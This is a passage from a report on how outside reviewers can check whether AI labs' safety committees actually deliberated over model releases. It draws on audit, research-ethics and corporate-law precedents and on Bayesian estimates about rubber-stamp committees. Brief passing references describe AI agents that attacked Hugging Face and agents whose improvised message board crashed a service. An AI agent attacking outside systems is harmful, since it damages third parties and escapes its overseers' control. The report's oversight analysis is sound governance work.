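In March 2025, NIH went further and told institutions to post the approved minutes of every biosafety committee meeting held on or after 1 June 2025, as soon as they had made any permitted redactions, according to Florida Atlantic University's *IBC Meeting Minutes*. People can still request older minutes, as Baylor College of Medicine's *IBC Meeting Minutes* explains. University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) reports that NIH also began publishing the names of all committee members. The committee at the University of Tennessee at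 Chattanooga interpreted the rule as permitting redaction of project titles only to protect trade or patent secrets, campus security or national security.

Anyone can now run some basic checks remotely. Kansas State University's *IBC Meeting Minutes* lists a meeting in every month from June 2025 to February 2026. Minutes posted by NIH (2025) for one of its own committees record a three-hour meeting on Microsoft Teams on 4 June. They name the members present, record a quorum and note that one member sent comments without attending. At Virginia Tech, 18 of the 19 members present voted to approve the previous meeting's minutes before a twentieth joined. An investigator with access to the call logs could check all these details.

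Even a list of dates can raise a useful question. The first five meetings that Florida Atlantic University lists, from June to October 2025, were all on the second Tuesday of the month. It lists no November meeting, and the December date, the 14th, was a Sunday. The Sunday date could easily be a typing error, or the committee may have voted by email. A reviewer would want to ask about it, though it isn't evidence of fabrication.

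Posted minutes still come from the committee itself, and at Virginia Tech the university's lawyers review them first. But publication makes them harder to change unnoticed, because web archives and campaigners may already have copies. U.S. Right to Know's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) meeting minutes*, for example, collects minutes the group obtained through freedom of information requests. An outsider could also try to check whether the minutes are complete by comparing the approved projects with NIH's public database of grants, though grant titles won't always match the titles in the minutes.

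Freedom of information laws don't generally reach private AI labs, and no funder requires the labs to publish minutes. Someone could still copy Hammond's method and ask every lab with a safety framework when its committee met in the past year, how many members attended and which release each decision concerned. A lab could answer without revealing anything technical, except perhaps about unreleased models. A government that buys AI models could also require this information in its contracts, much as NIH attached its rules to research funding.

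## Judging whether the committee deliberated

Call logs and messages can establish that five people joined a call on 3 June. They can't show whether those five weighed the evidence or waved the release through. Much of deliberation happens in people's heads, so a reviewer needs a definition built from things that leave traces. A committee can fairly claim to have deliberated over a decision if:

- members had the relevant evidence in time to study it;
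- they questioned it;
- they considered at least one alternative to what staff had proposed;
- they recorded any disagreement and how they resolved it;
- they could have decided otherwise.

A committee can deliberate in writing without ever meeting. Its members may also agree from the start, which leaves no disagreement to record. Reviewers are most likely to overlook whether the committee could still have changed the outcome. A committee may have the formal power to stop a launch, but if the company has already promised the model to a customer for the next day, the reviewer should ask whether a refusal would have made any difference.

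Few frameworks explicitly promise deliberation, so a committee can fail to meet this definition without breaching its framework. The reviewer should publish the definition with the finding and report separately on each part of the definition. "Members had the papers for four days and asked for another test, but considered no option except release" is more useful than a yes or no.

| Part | Evidence in a release decision | Warning sign |
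|---|---|---|
| Evidence in time | Staff sent the test results days ahead, and members opened them | Members first saw the results on a slide |
| Questioning | Written questions, with answers from staff | Staff presented and nobody asked anything |
| Alternatives | A paper comparing full release, limited release and delay | Only one option in the papers |
| Disagreement | A vote count and a summary of objections | The word "unanimous" after every item |
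| Freedom to decide otherwise | The launch team waited for the answer | The company had already announced the date |

### Why a sign-off shows so little

Company auditors often face a similar problem. A manager is supposed to review a set of figures for errors, and the file contains the manager's signature. The PCAOB's staff guidance, *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2013), warns that checking for the signature provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works. The manager may have signed without reading the figures, or read them without knowing what an error would look like.

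The guidance separates a review's design from its operation. The auditor tests the design by asking whether competent people following the procedure would catch a serious error. Testing the operation involves picking particular reviews and finding out what the reviewer did, which differences they investigated and whether anyone corrected the problems.

In one example in the guidance, a company has four branches. Every month, each branch's controller compares the branch's expenses with last year's and with the forecast, investigates any difference above a set threshold, and discusses the results with the chief financial officer. The auditor considers whether the threshold is low enough to catch a serious error. For selected months, the auditor repeats the analysis using the same information the controller had and compares the results. The auditor also observes some of the discussions or reads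 summaries of them, and inspects what the chief financial officer received.

A safety committee that sees only one overall risk rating is like a manager who checks only total revenue, because good results in other areas can hide a bad one. If staff flag a result only when it passes a very high threshold, members can read every page they receive and still miss a problem that falls below it. The PCAOB also expects auditors to test the reports on which a review relies. At a lab, the reviewer could compare some of the figures in a Capabilities Report with the original test results, and check whether staff ran any tests that the report leaves out.

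A year without a disaster is poor evidence that a safety committee did its job. The same reasoning applies in financial auditing. Under the standard now published as PCAOB's *AS 2201*, an auditor can't infer that a control is effective because the accounts contained no errors, as noted in the 2013 guidance.

The comparison is limited because the guidance concerns financial reporting. Under the guidance, comparing figures with a budget may not be precise enough for complex or unpredictable accounts, and judgements about a new model's dangers are even less predictable. Even professional auditors have struggled with these tests. In its 2010 inspections, the PCAOB examined 309 audits and found that in 46 of them (15%), the auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion on the company's controls. Its inspectors often cited weak testing of management reviews among the failures. The biggest firms'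 inspection results have since improved greatly, but *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) questions whether this is because the firms improved or because the regulator became more lenient.

Auditors can test a review by asking people about it, watching it, reading the records or repeating the work. They combine these methods because each has a weakness.

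### What inspectors found at Johns Hopkins

Research ethics boards, which US law calls institutional review boards, decide whether studies on human subjects can go ahead. They are probably the best precedent for a lab's safety committee, because their members review documents written by colleagues who want approval, and many members work for the institution that would benefit from the research.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation *IRB records* (2020) requires these boards to keep minutes detailed enough to show who attended, what the board did, how many members voted for, voted against or abstained, and why the board required changes to a study or rejected it. The minutes must also summarise the discussion of "controverted issues" and their resolution. FDA officials can inspect and copy the records. If the institution refuses, the agency may disregard the study when it reviews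 an application to test or sell a product.

FDA and OHRP's later guidance, *Minutes of Institutional Review Board (IRB) Meetings* (2017), defines controverted issues as those that cause dispute among members during a meeting. The minutes don't have to name who voted which way, but a board that writes only "passed unanimously" breaks the rule, because those words don't show how many people voted or whether anyone abstained.

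In July 2001, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees federally supported research, tested Johns Hopkins University's boards against a similar rule after a healthy volunteer in a study there died after inhaling the chemical hexamethonium. Five OHRP staff, three outside experts and an FDA representative spent three days at Hopkins. They read the files on more than 60 studies and all available minutes since 1998, and listened to tapes of two recent meetings (OHRP 2001). They also interviewed the boards' three chairs, 21 members, all the administrative staff and several researchers.

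The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) found that review boards at Johns Hopkins had not individually presented or discussed most new studies at a full meeting, although the regulations required this for any study that didn't qualify for a faster procedure. The boards reviewed ongoing studies in much the same way. At the medical school, nobody had yet written minutes for 18 of the last 21 meetings. OHRP suspended the university's permission to conduct federally supported research on people, then restored it with restrictions three days later, after Hopkins produced a plan to correct the problems.

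Hopkins disputed the main finding, saying that a smaller group identified all the issues by screening studies before the full meeting. Its dean, Edward Miller, called many of the complaints "bureaucratic", citing the one about how long the minutes took to type, according to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*. He had a point about the typing, since the regulations set no deadline for minutes. But slow typing doesn't explain why the boards failed to discuss most studies, a conclusion OHRP drew from tapes and interviews as well as the existing minutes.

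In its reply, OHRP (2001) also explained why it hadn't noticed earlier. It had already received the boards' written policies and a report from Hopkins, but neither showed that the full boards were skipping most reviews. Officials discovered this only by visiting. A reader of an AI lab's framework is in a similar position to OHRP before the visit.

The inspectors described the chairs, members and staff as sincerely committed to protecting research subjects, but suspected that the medical school's two boards had too much work. A safety committee could fail for the same reason. A reviewer should therefore divide the length of each meeting by the number of decisions on its agenda. A 40-minute meeting on eight releases, for example, leaves an average of five minutes for each.

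Hopkins was not the only institution with these problems. *Inadequate IRB Records*, a page from OHRP's parent department, HHS, describes the same lack of discussion at full meetings and lists record-keeping failures at other institutions as late as 2022. Earlier, OHRP was concerned that Howard University's board had approved numerous studies while still having substantive questions about how researchers would conduct them.

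OHRP had two advantages that a reviewer of an AI lab usually lacks. It could stop federally supported research, and it could compare what happened with a clear rule, because the regulations required a full meeting with a majority present. But any reviewer with good access can still use its methods of reading files, listening to recordings and talking to people at every level.

### Interviewing members and staff

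Asking members whether they deliberated is nearly useless, because everyone will say yes. The reviewer should ask about a particular decision and start with open questions, such as:

- Which test result worried you most, and what did you do about it?
- What result would have made you oppose the release?
- What did you ask for and not get?
- What was the best argument for waiting?
- Did anyone change their mind?

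It is especially useful to ask members what result would have led them to oppose the release. Their answers may reasonably differ, since they know about different risks. If no member can describe such a result, the committee probably wasn't making a decision.

Committee members can rehearse for interviews, perhaps for hours with the lab's lawyers, and then describe a careful discussion that never took place. The reviewer can make this harder by not announcing which decisions the questions will cover and by asking for a checkable detail after each general answer. If a member says she pressed staff about a biology test, the reviewer asks whom she pressed, how, and what they sent back, then looks for the message. Preparation can also help honest members, who will remember more after rereading the file, so interviewees should get a chance to correct their answers once they have seen the papers.

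An analyst who wrote papers for the committee can say whether it ever sent back questions, and the manager who ran the launch can say whether anyone seriously prepared for the committee to refuse it. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell reviewers about compliance problems they haven't raised with upper management, though they also warn that employees may censor themselves. Even where an access agreement limits what the reviewer can publish from interviews, the reviewer can use the answers to decide which records to request.

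### Watching a meeting

Bank supervisors in Europe sometimes sit in on board meetings at the banks they oversee. Danièle Nouy, then the top supervisor at the European Central Bank (ECB), said this let them see "how effectively a board is functioning" (Koranyi, *ECB supervisors to attend some bank board meetings to raise concerns*, 2016). They might also attend to raise concerns about the bank.

The ECB doesn't rely on these visits. In answer to a request for documents, the ECB (2023) wrote that supervisors attend only occasionally and decide case by case, and that it kept no central register of the meetings they had attended. According to ECIIA's *Good governance in a changing environment*, supervisors also assess documents, meet people in key posts and judge whether directors are fit for their jobs. Without a register, outsiders can't easily study whether attendance has helped supervisors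 spot weak boards, so the practice is more a precedent for access than proof that observing meetings works.

An observer can notice things that minutes usually omit, such as how long the chair talks before anyone else does, or whether staff can answer a question that isn't on their slides. The observer should stay silent, because a supervisor who raises a concern learns how the board responds to supervisors, not how it treats its own staff.

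Members may also deliberate more carefully because they are being observed. Homewood and colleagues cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Recordings of meetings held before the lab agreed to the review would avoid most of this problem. If there are none, the reviewer could attend several meetings and check whether members asked as many written questions in the months before and after as they did during that period. If the questions stop when the reviewer leaves, members were probably asking them for the reviewer's benefit.

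### Reading the papers and minutes

Good minutes can expose poor deliberation in surprising detail. After the suspension, the Hopkins boards used verbatim transcripts as minutes, and the university had to send them to the government. OHRP (2001) described what it had read in a letter that October:

- An investigator told the board that it didn't have the whole protocol (the detailed plan for the study). A member thought the consent form was inaccurate, but said "it's not worth holding up the study to fix it". The board approved the study.
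- An investigator who didn't sit on the board got a study added to the end of the agenda. No member had received the papers, and the board approved it anyway.
- A board approved cancer trials with no cancer specialist present. "I wish we had an oncologist here," the chair said.
- The chair dominated the discussion of many studies, which appeared to discourage other members from raising important issues.

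These boards were working through a backlog of suspended studies, which may explain some of the haste. But they met within weeks of a national scandal, and the university knew that OHRP would read the transcripts, so expecting outside scrutiny evidently doesn't make every committee careful. In the same letter, OHRP commended a different Hopkins board, at the Bayview Medical Center, for the quality of its reviews, so the records also helped OHRP distinguish better reviews from worse ones.

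OHRP concluded that the minutes generally appeared to meet the legal requirements, apart from some that recorded votes only as "unanimous". Minutes can therefore meet the requirements even when the discussion was inadequate, and a reviewer who checks only for the required contents would miss this. OHRP suggested that Hopkins consider alternatives to verbatim transcripts, and the 2017 guidance doesn't expect them. This is sensible because transcripts are long and people may speak less freely if every remark could end up in court. But the oncologist remark would probably have been left out of an ordinary summary.

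An AI lab's lawyers may well edit the committee's minutes before members approve them. Removing legal advice or a careless joke is normal, but changing "two members wanted to wait for the second test" to "the committee discussed testing" removes the evidence of deliberation, even if the minutes are authentic and every word is true. Such an edit can also hurt a good committee by making a serious argument look like a formality.

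The reviewer should ask for the secretary's notes and earlier drafts of the minutes. If the lab withholds the drafts as privileged, the reviewer should ask for a description of the lawyers' changes. Questions that members sent to staff are often better evidence than the minutes. The papers given to members are also worth reading, because they show what members were asked to do. A paper that recommends release, gives one page to the benefits and mentions no other option leaves members little to decide.

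### Repeating the review

The most demanding test is to give the committee's papers to other qualified people and see what they make of them. A reviewer could do it as follows:

1. Collect the papers exactly as members had them when they decided, without later corrections.
2. Find two or three experts who played no part in the decision.
3. Ask each expert, separately, to write down what they would ask and what they would decide.
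4. Only then show them the committee's questions and decision.

The experts' decisions matter less than their questions, because reasonable people can disagree about whether to release a model. One expert's objection to a release doesn't discredit the committee's approval. But if all three experts immediately ask why a biology test covers only half the planned cases, and no member asked this in the meeting, the members probably didn't read the report closely. Alternatively, a member may have asked outside the meeting, which the reviewer can raise in interviews.

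Hindsight is the main danger. Someone who knows that a model later helped a criminal will find warnings in the committee's papers that looked minor at the time. OHRP faced this problem at Hopkins because its inspectors knew a volunteer had died. They criticised the board for not obtaining published literature that linked hexamethonium to lung damage. Their criticism is fairly sound because it doesn't depend on the death. Routine database searches could have found the literature, and a board could reasonably have asked for one before anyone inhaled the chemical. Hopkins's own investigators also concluded that the board hadn't had enough evidence to be confident the chemical was safe.

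The reviewer can reduce hindsight bias by removing the model's name and mixing the papers with those from releases that went well. If the experts find alarming gaps in every set, the gaps in the notorious set are weaker evidence against the committee. Removing the name won't disguise a famous incident, because nearly all AI safety experts would recognise papers about the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The reviewer would then have to tell readers that the experts knew the outcome.

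In a second round, the experts would also receive any test results that staff kept from the committee, which would show whether the omissions mattered. If they did, the fault may lie with the staff rather than the committee members.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that audits of leading AI companies should cover how they make safety decisions, and that auditors should have access to governance records and staff interviews. But they think auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest of their four levels of scrutiny, and that this level is not yet feasible. Someone who staged a year of deliberation, with planted questions and invented objections, might therefore pass all of these tests. Staging it would take a lot of work and many willing participants, and a lab that cared so little about its committee would more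 likely neglect it.

### Committees that never object

When a committee has only a short record, the fact that it has never blocked anything is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than people often think.

Take some invented numbers. A serious committee has a 10% chance of delaying each release, and a rubber stamp never delays one. The chance that the serious committee delays nothing in ten decisions is

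0.9 × 0.9 × ... × 0.9 (ten times) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

So about 35% of serious committees would have a record identical to a rubber stamp's. If the reviewer began by thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a rubber stamp after ten decisions without a delay:

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.35) ≈ 0.74.

The record has raised the probability from 50% to about 74%, which justifies more questions but not an accusation. The result depends on how often a serious committee would delay a release and how many decisions the reviewer can see:

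| Decisions without a delay | If a serious committee delays 5% of releases | If it delays 10% | If it delays 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 74% | 90% |
| 20 | 74% | 89% | 99% |
| 30 | 82% | 96% | Over 99% |

The result also depends on the reviewer's initial estimate. A reviewer who started with a 20% probability that the committee was a rubber stamp, perhaps because its members have strong reputations, would reach only about 42% after ten decisions.

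The calculation assumes that each release is independent of the others, which is too simple. If the same excellent team tests every model, a serious committee might go for years without needing to delay one. Staff who know that the committee is strict may also hold back a weak model until they have fixed it. The committee then has no reason to object because staff take it seriously, and the evidence will be in their messages, such as "they'll never accept this without the second test".

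Counting requests for further evidence is clearly a better test than counting delays, which are rare even at good committees. Suppose a serious committee asks for more evidence in half of its decisions, and a rubber stamp never does. The serious committee would go ten decisions without asking only about 0.1% of the time. If a reviewer initially thought the two equally likely, a record of ten decisions with no requests would make a rubber stamp more than 99% likely. These inputs are invented, so the exact figure is only illustrative.

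A delay doesn't prove that a committee deliberated either. Management may want more time for commercial reasons and let the committee take credit for the delay. If a rubber-stamp committee has a 2% chance of appearing to order such a delay at each decision, seeing at least one delay across ten decisions would still leave about a 22% probability that the committee is a rubber stamp, again starting from even odds. The two delays that OpenAI's SSC requested are therefore helpful evidence, but hard to weigh without knowing how many releases it considered.

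### Decisions made before the meeting

Members of any committee talk between meetings, and a chair who wants a productive discussion will find out beforehand what worries people. These conversations become a problem when they settle the matter and the meeting only records the result.

At Hopkins, an executive subcommittee reviewed studies before the full board met. OHRP did not object to having such a group, but its inspectors unanimously found that Hopkins used it "to preempt review" by the full board for most studies. In some cases the subcommittee left concerns unresolved, and the minutes did not show that the full board had dealt with them. If an AI lab's committee holds pre-meetings, a reviewer should check whether the full committee addressed each question they left open.

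Under the 2017 guidance for research ethics boards, members can't vote by email before a meeting. A board can consider views sent in by an absent member but can't count them as a vote. If a chair suspends a study between meetings for safety reasons, the chair should report it to the board, and the minutes should summarise the discussion. AI labs could easily adopt this last practice by having the chair report any informal decision at the next meeting and record who took part.

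To find decisions that nobody reported, the reviewer can put in order the dates on which staff drafted the decision record, the launch team booked its announcement, the company told customers, and members met. Staff normally prepare a recommendation for members to change, so an early draft isn't suspicious on its own. It is more useful to compare the draft with the final version across many decisions. If the two match every time, including the conditions, the members had no visible effect at the meetings.

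The members may have influenced the decision before the meeting. For example, they may have spent two weeks commenting on the test plan, and staff may have done everything they asked by the time they met. The reviewer should then apply the definition of deliberation to those two weeks, checking whether all the members took part or only the chair and one ally. But if the chief executive and the chair really made the decision on a call, the other members didn't deliberate, however good the discussion at the meeting was. Such a call might not break any rule in OpenAI's framework, since Leadership can act without the SAG, but it would still be misleading to say that the group had deliberated and approved the release.

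### Tracing what happened to the decision

A careful decision does not protect people if the company ignores it. In the Hopkins study, the investigators changed the solution used to dissolve the chemical, and later the equipment that delivered it, without the board's approval. They also skipped a test that the approved plan required for each solution. OHRP found that the boards sent approval letters before receiving the revisions they had requested and confirming that they were adequate. The institution also had no adequate written procedure for deciding which studies needed an independent check that nothing important had changed since the review.

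Each of these failures has an obvious counterpart at an AI lab, where engineers often keep adjusting a model and its safeguards until launch. The reviewer should therefore break the decision into conditions and follow each one separately. In the invented case from June, where the approval depended on one more biology test, the reviewer would check:

- who decided that the model had passed, and whether they set the passing score before seeing the result;
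- whether the lab released the same version of the model that staff had tested;
- whether the safeguards described in the committee's papers were on at launch, and still on a month later.

When a committee approves a release conditionally, it leaves part of the decision to whoever judges the result, so it matters who that was. If the committee required only that the results be "satisfactory", the launch manager may have decided that they were. A committee that keeps control will name the score it wants or ask to see the result before the release.

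A reviewer can easily forget to check whether the lab tested the same version of the model that it deployed. Labs can identify each saved version, so the reviewer can compare the identifier in the test results with the one in the deployment log. If they differ, someone should have judged whether the change was big enough to need another review, and the reviewer should ask for that judgement in writing. A small change to the model's tone may not matter, but further training on biology papers would.

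Where the committee only advises, the reviewer looks for management's response to each recommendation, including who rejected any of them, when and why. Where the committee ordered a delay, the reviewer compares the launch calendar before and after the order and finds out what staff did with the extra time. If the committee delayed a release by one week for a test that takes three weeks, either someone shortened the test or the lab released the model without completing it.

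## Reaching a finding when records are missing or withheld

A reviewer who asks a lab for 12 decision records may get nine and a letter saying the other three are confidential. Those three may describe excellent reviews, or they may not exist. The reviewer still has to publish a finding, and its wording depends partly on who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses if neither side can show what happened.

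### Three ways to treat a gap

The reviewer could presume that the lab complied, report that its claim is "not verified", or presume that it didn't comply.

If outsiders presume compliance when records are missing, a lab with no minutes does better than one whose minutes record a hurried meeting. The lab writes and keeps nearly all the evidence, so its lawyers would have a reason to recommend writing less down. The presumption does protect a lab from accusations that nobody can support. A false report that a lab skipped a safety review could lose it customers and would be hard to take back. Courts also normally require the accuser to prove an accusation.

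Presuming non-compliance when records are missing gives a lab a reason to produce them rather than withhold them. A lab can often find a decision record in an afternoon, while an outsider might need a lawsuit to get it. Tax authorities use similar reasoning when they expect people who claim an expense to keep the receipt. A wrongful accusation is also easier to correct, because the lab can clear its name by producing the record, whereas wrongly clearing a lab may leave a dangerous model in use.

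Labs sometimes have good reasons to refuse a request for committee records, and anyone can make one. If every refusal counted as proof of guilt, a competitor could force a lab to reveal secrets or damage its reputation by sending more requests. This would be hardest on the labs that promise the most, because a lab whose framework names no committee has no committee records to withhold.

When records are missing or withheld, the best starting point is a finding of "not verified," which is accurate whether or not the committee met and deliberated as the framework states. But readers can read it as clearing the lab or as accusing it. And if every lab gets the same two words, no lab benefits from sharing its records. The reviewer should add what they asked for and how the lab answered. If the finding is "Not verified: the lab declined to give the date of the meeting," readers can see that the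 lab turned down an easy chance to support its claim.

The consequences of a mistake should affect how people act on a finding more than what the outside reviewer concludes. A hospital could reasonably refuse to buy a model without proof of a safety review, even if it thinks a review probably took place. But the outside reviewer shouldn't write that no safety review took place just because it would be dangerous if none had.

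A lab's failure to produce a record sometimes justifies an adverse inference, which is a conclusion that the record doesn't exist or would count against the lab. The inference is well supported if the lab had promised to make or share the record, the reviewer specifically asked for it, producing it would have been little burden, and the lab gave no good reason for refusing. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with a fair process for settling disagreements.

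The two accounting standards cited in support are more cautious. An auditor who can't get enough evidence normally either gives an opinion with a stated exception or declines to give an opinion. An adverse opinion, that the accounts are materially wrong, requires evidence that they are.

The classic adverse inference comes from *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case of 1722. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce them in court, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. Nobody doubted that the stones had existed or that the goldsmith's shop had taken them. A reviewer often doesn't know whether a decision record ever existed, so a lab's refusal to produce one supports a weaker conclusion than the goldsmith's refusal did.

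### How Delaware courts read silent minutes

Directors of a Delaware corporation are rarely liable for failing to oversee it. A stockholder has to show that they acted in bad faith, either by making no attempt to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to the board or by setting one up and knowingly ignoring it. Stockholders usually have to make this case from the company's own records, so they often rely on what is missing from the minutes.

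Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, compares the board minutes of Blue Bell, an ice cream company, with what its managers knew before a listeria outbreak killed three people. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. According to the complaint, the board's minutes from January to April 2014 record no discussion of listeria. The April minutes record that "plant operations were discussed briefly" and that an environmental regulator had given a good report. In September the directors heard that a sanitation audit had gone well. The board was apparently receiving favorable reports without the test results.

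The lower court had dismissed the case because it thought the stockholder was complaining that Blue Bell's safety controls had worked badly, which isn't enough to sustain a claim. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal. The directors had pointed out that Blue Bell followed food safety regulations, gave its employees manuals and commissioned audits. Strine answered that this showed only that management was meeting standard requirements, not that the board monitored safety. An AI lab makes a similar mistake if it answers a question about its safety committee by describing how thoroughly its staff test models.

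A court made a stronger statement in 2021, in the lawsuit over Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing had given stockholders 44,100 documents, and the court thought it reasonable to infer that "exculpatory information not reflected in the document production does not exist". In other words, if the directors had discussed aircraft safety, Boeing would have handed over records showing it.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021), a commentary by a law firm that advises boards, lists the gaps the court noticed. Management sent the board nothing about the first crash for more than a week. A later board call about it was optional. The audit committee gave the crash parts of five-minute slots and discussed supply chains, factory disruption and legal issues. The firm warns directors that stockholders will argue, often successfully, that anything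 undocumented didn't happen.

A reviewer shouldn't adopt that argument as a rule. Both decisions only allowed a lawsuit to continue, and at that stage the court has heard no witnesses and must draw every fair inference in the stockholder's favour. If it is reasonable to think either that the directors never discussed safety or that they discussed it and the secretary wrote very little, the court must assume they never discussed it. At a trial, the stockholder would have had to show that this was more likely than not, and the directors could have testified about discussions that the minutes omitted. Both cases settled before trial, so no court decided what the directors had discussed.

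Short minutes can have an innocent explanation, because private companies often keep minutes that list topics without describing the discussion. Blue Bell was privately held, as Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* notes, and so are many AI labs.

The Boeing inference was still reasonable because Boeing had produced so much and had every reason to include anything that helped its directors. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that a committee reviewed a model and left a record, then asks for the record and receives nothing. A lab that held the record would have produced it 90% of the time, and a lab without one never could. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the review took place:

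0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.29.

The probability drops from 80% to 29%. But if a lab that held the record would have produced it only 5% of the time, because labs rarely release such records, the probability drops only to about 79%.

If a lab ignores a stranger's email, its silence is almost no evidence that the committee departed from its framework. A missing record is stronger evidence if the lab has promised a reviewer all of the committee's records. A reviewer with good access can therefore use the same gap to justify conclusions that a journalist with no access cannot.

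### Never made, destroyed, refused or privileged

A lab may fail to produce a record because nobody made it, someone destroyed it, the lab refuses to show it, or it contains legal advice. The reviewer should find out which reason applies before drawing any inference, and get the lab's answer in writing.

If nobody made a record, the lab may have broken a promise even if the review took place. OpenAI, for example, promises in its Preparedness Framework to document the decision and reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). An unrecorded SAG review would break that promise but could still satisfy the promise to review. The outside reviewer should report on each promise separately, and look for other traces of the SAG's review, such as messages or members' own notes.

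What a reviewer can infer from destroyed records depends on when the lab deleted them and what it knew at the time. The loss of last year's chat messages is suspicious if the lab switched on automatic deletion a week after agreeing to a review, but not if it has always deleted messages after 90 days. US federal courts make a similar distinction when a party loses electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit. A judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to that party only if it meant to deprive its opponent of them. Carelessness can lead to milder remedies.

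OpenAI lost some records in July 2026, apparently by accident. Its agents had been communicating on an improvised message board, and their activity crashed the service that hosted it. Not For Private Gain reports that rebuilding the service also wiped the board. Engineers repairing a server may not think to preserve evidence, so a reviewer's first letter should ask the lab to stop automatic deletion and to copy relevant systems before rebuilding them. The reviewer should also ask who else received the missing records, since those recipients may still have copies.

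A lab that refuses to produce a record should at least say whether it exists. A lab sometimes has good reasons to withhold what a committee said about a model's weaknesses, but it is much harder to justify hiding whether the committee made any decision about a model that the public can already use. If a lab won't disclose even that, the reviewer should report the refusal prominently.

Privilege needs different treatment because the law allows companies to get confidential legal advice. But privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A committee member can't refuse to say whether a meeting took place just because she also told a lawyer about it. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary business email doesn't make it privileged either.

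Courts generally don't draw an adverse inference from a valid claim of privilege, and Delaware's rules of evidence forbid it. Reviewers should do the same. Labs also have a practical reason to withhold legal advice, since showing it to an outsider usually waives the privilege. If OpenAI let a reviewer read its lawyers' memo about the Hugging Face attack, it might have to give the memo to California too.

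A lab can't fairly make a claim and then use privilege to stop anyone from checking it. Suppose it says its lawyers approved skipping committee review for a model, much as Murati testified that Altman once told her. If the lab won't show the advice or let the lawyers confirm that they gave it, the reviewer should treat the excuse as unsupported. Courts often take a similar view of companies that rely on their lawyers' advice and then try to keep it secret.

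### The case for secrecy

Labs have reasons besides legal advice to keep their committees' records confidential. Members may speak less freely if they expect outsiders to read their words. A member who doubts a model's safety might stay quiet, or call the chair instead of raising the concern in the meeting, and the reviewer would then lose the best evidence of deliberation. This is a good argument for not publishing who said what, but it doesn't justify withholding the date, the number of people present or the outcome.

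Security is a more serious concern for some committee papers. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviewers could learn about a lab's defences, training methods and release schedule. But they also note that Anthropic has external certification for its information security and that OpenAI commits to third-party audits of its security controls, so both companies accept that outsiders can examine some of their most sensitive work. Brundage and colleagues compare AI audits with mergers, in which a small "clean team" reads a company's confidential files and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. A lab could similarly let two people read its committee's papers.

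Lawyers worry that an honest record of doubt will be used as evidence in a lawsuit. OpenAI has particular reason to worry while California is suing it, and a court could also order a reviewer to hand over notes. But after the Boeing case, the law firm quoted in CLS Blue Sky Blog advised boards to document their safety oversight in agendas, minutes and information packs, because the lack of such evidence in Boeing's records had hurt its directors. However, a lab could follow that advice and still show the records to no one until a court orders it to.

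Reviews also take time and money. Homewood and colleagues point out that lawyers may have to supervise document disclosure, and that some costs are the same for small companies as for large ones. Committee records should be among the cheaper things to review, since even a busy committee is unlikely to make more than a few dozen major decisions a year.

Private inspection is the practical answer to most of these problems. The reviewer reads the records on the lab's premises, takes no copies and publishes only conclusions. If the lab has to hide part of a record, it labels each redaction with a reason and an approximate length, such as "two paragraphs, legal advice", so that readers can judge how much the reviewer missed.

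Private inspection leaves the lab with some risk, and the public still has to take the reviewer's word. How much the public can trust the reviewer's conclusions depends on who publishes them and how specific they are.

### What the WilmerHale summary can support

OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he returned within days. A committee of the new board then oversaw an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary, but it never published a full report. According to the summary, WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the earlier board. The firm found that the earlier board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. It concluded that the board removed him because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about product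 safety, security or finances.

Readers can reasonably accept that WilmerHale, a major law firm, carried out a substantial investigation and reached roughly these conclusions, because OpenAI would have taken a serious risk by inventing them. But WilmerHale might not have publicly corrected a misleading emphasis, because lawyers owe their clients confidentiality.

Readers can't judge from the summary whether the conclusions were right, because it omits the evidence, the questions WilmerHale asked witnesses and any records the firm failed to get. It also doesn't mention the Deployment Safety Board, so readers can't use it to settle the dispute over what Altman told directors about the GPT-4 approvals. WilmerHale may have investigated this thoroughly and counted a false statement about a safety approval as a matter of trust, in which case readers wouldn't know that the loss of trust involved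 safety.

A summary of a committee review should report narrow facts before general conclusions. "We found decision records for 11 of the 12 releases" leaves less room for selective emphasis than "the company takes its procedures seriously." The reviewer should write the summary, or at least sign it, and say whether a fuller written report exists. Law firms sometimes give their findings orally, so there may be no report to withhold.

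Christiano (2026), the newest known member of OpenAI's SSC, writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge OpenAI and all other AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He also says that his joining neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices. By his standard, a reviewer shouldn't give a lab credit for good discussions that outsiders can't check, even if the committee's members are as well qualified as he is.

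The standard is harder to apply to deliberation than to releases. From outside, a model that the committee delayed for a month looks the same as a model that engineers finished a month late. Good results can also come from luck. But a committee can choose to make more of its behaviour verifiable, and Christiano can now suggest this. The SSC could publish how often it met in the past year, which releases it reviewed and how many it delayed, and let an outsider check this information against its files.

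### Assurance levels

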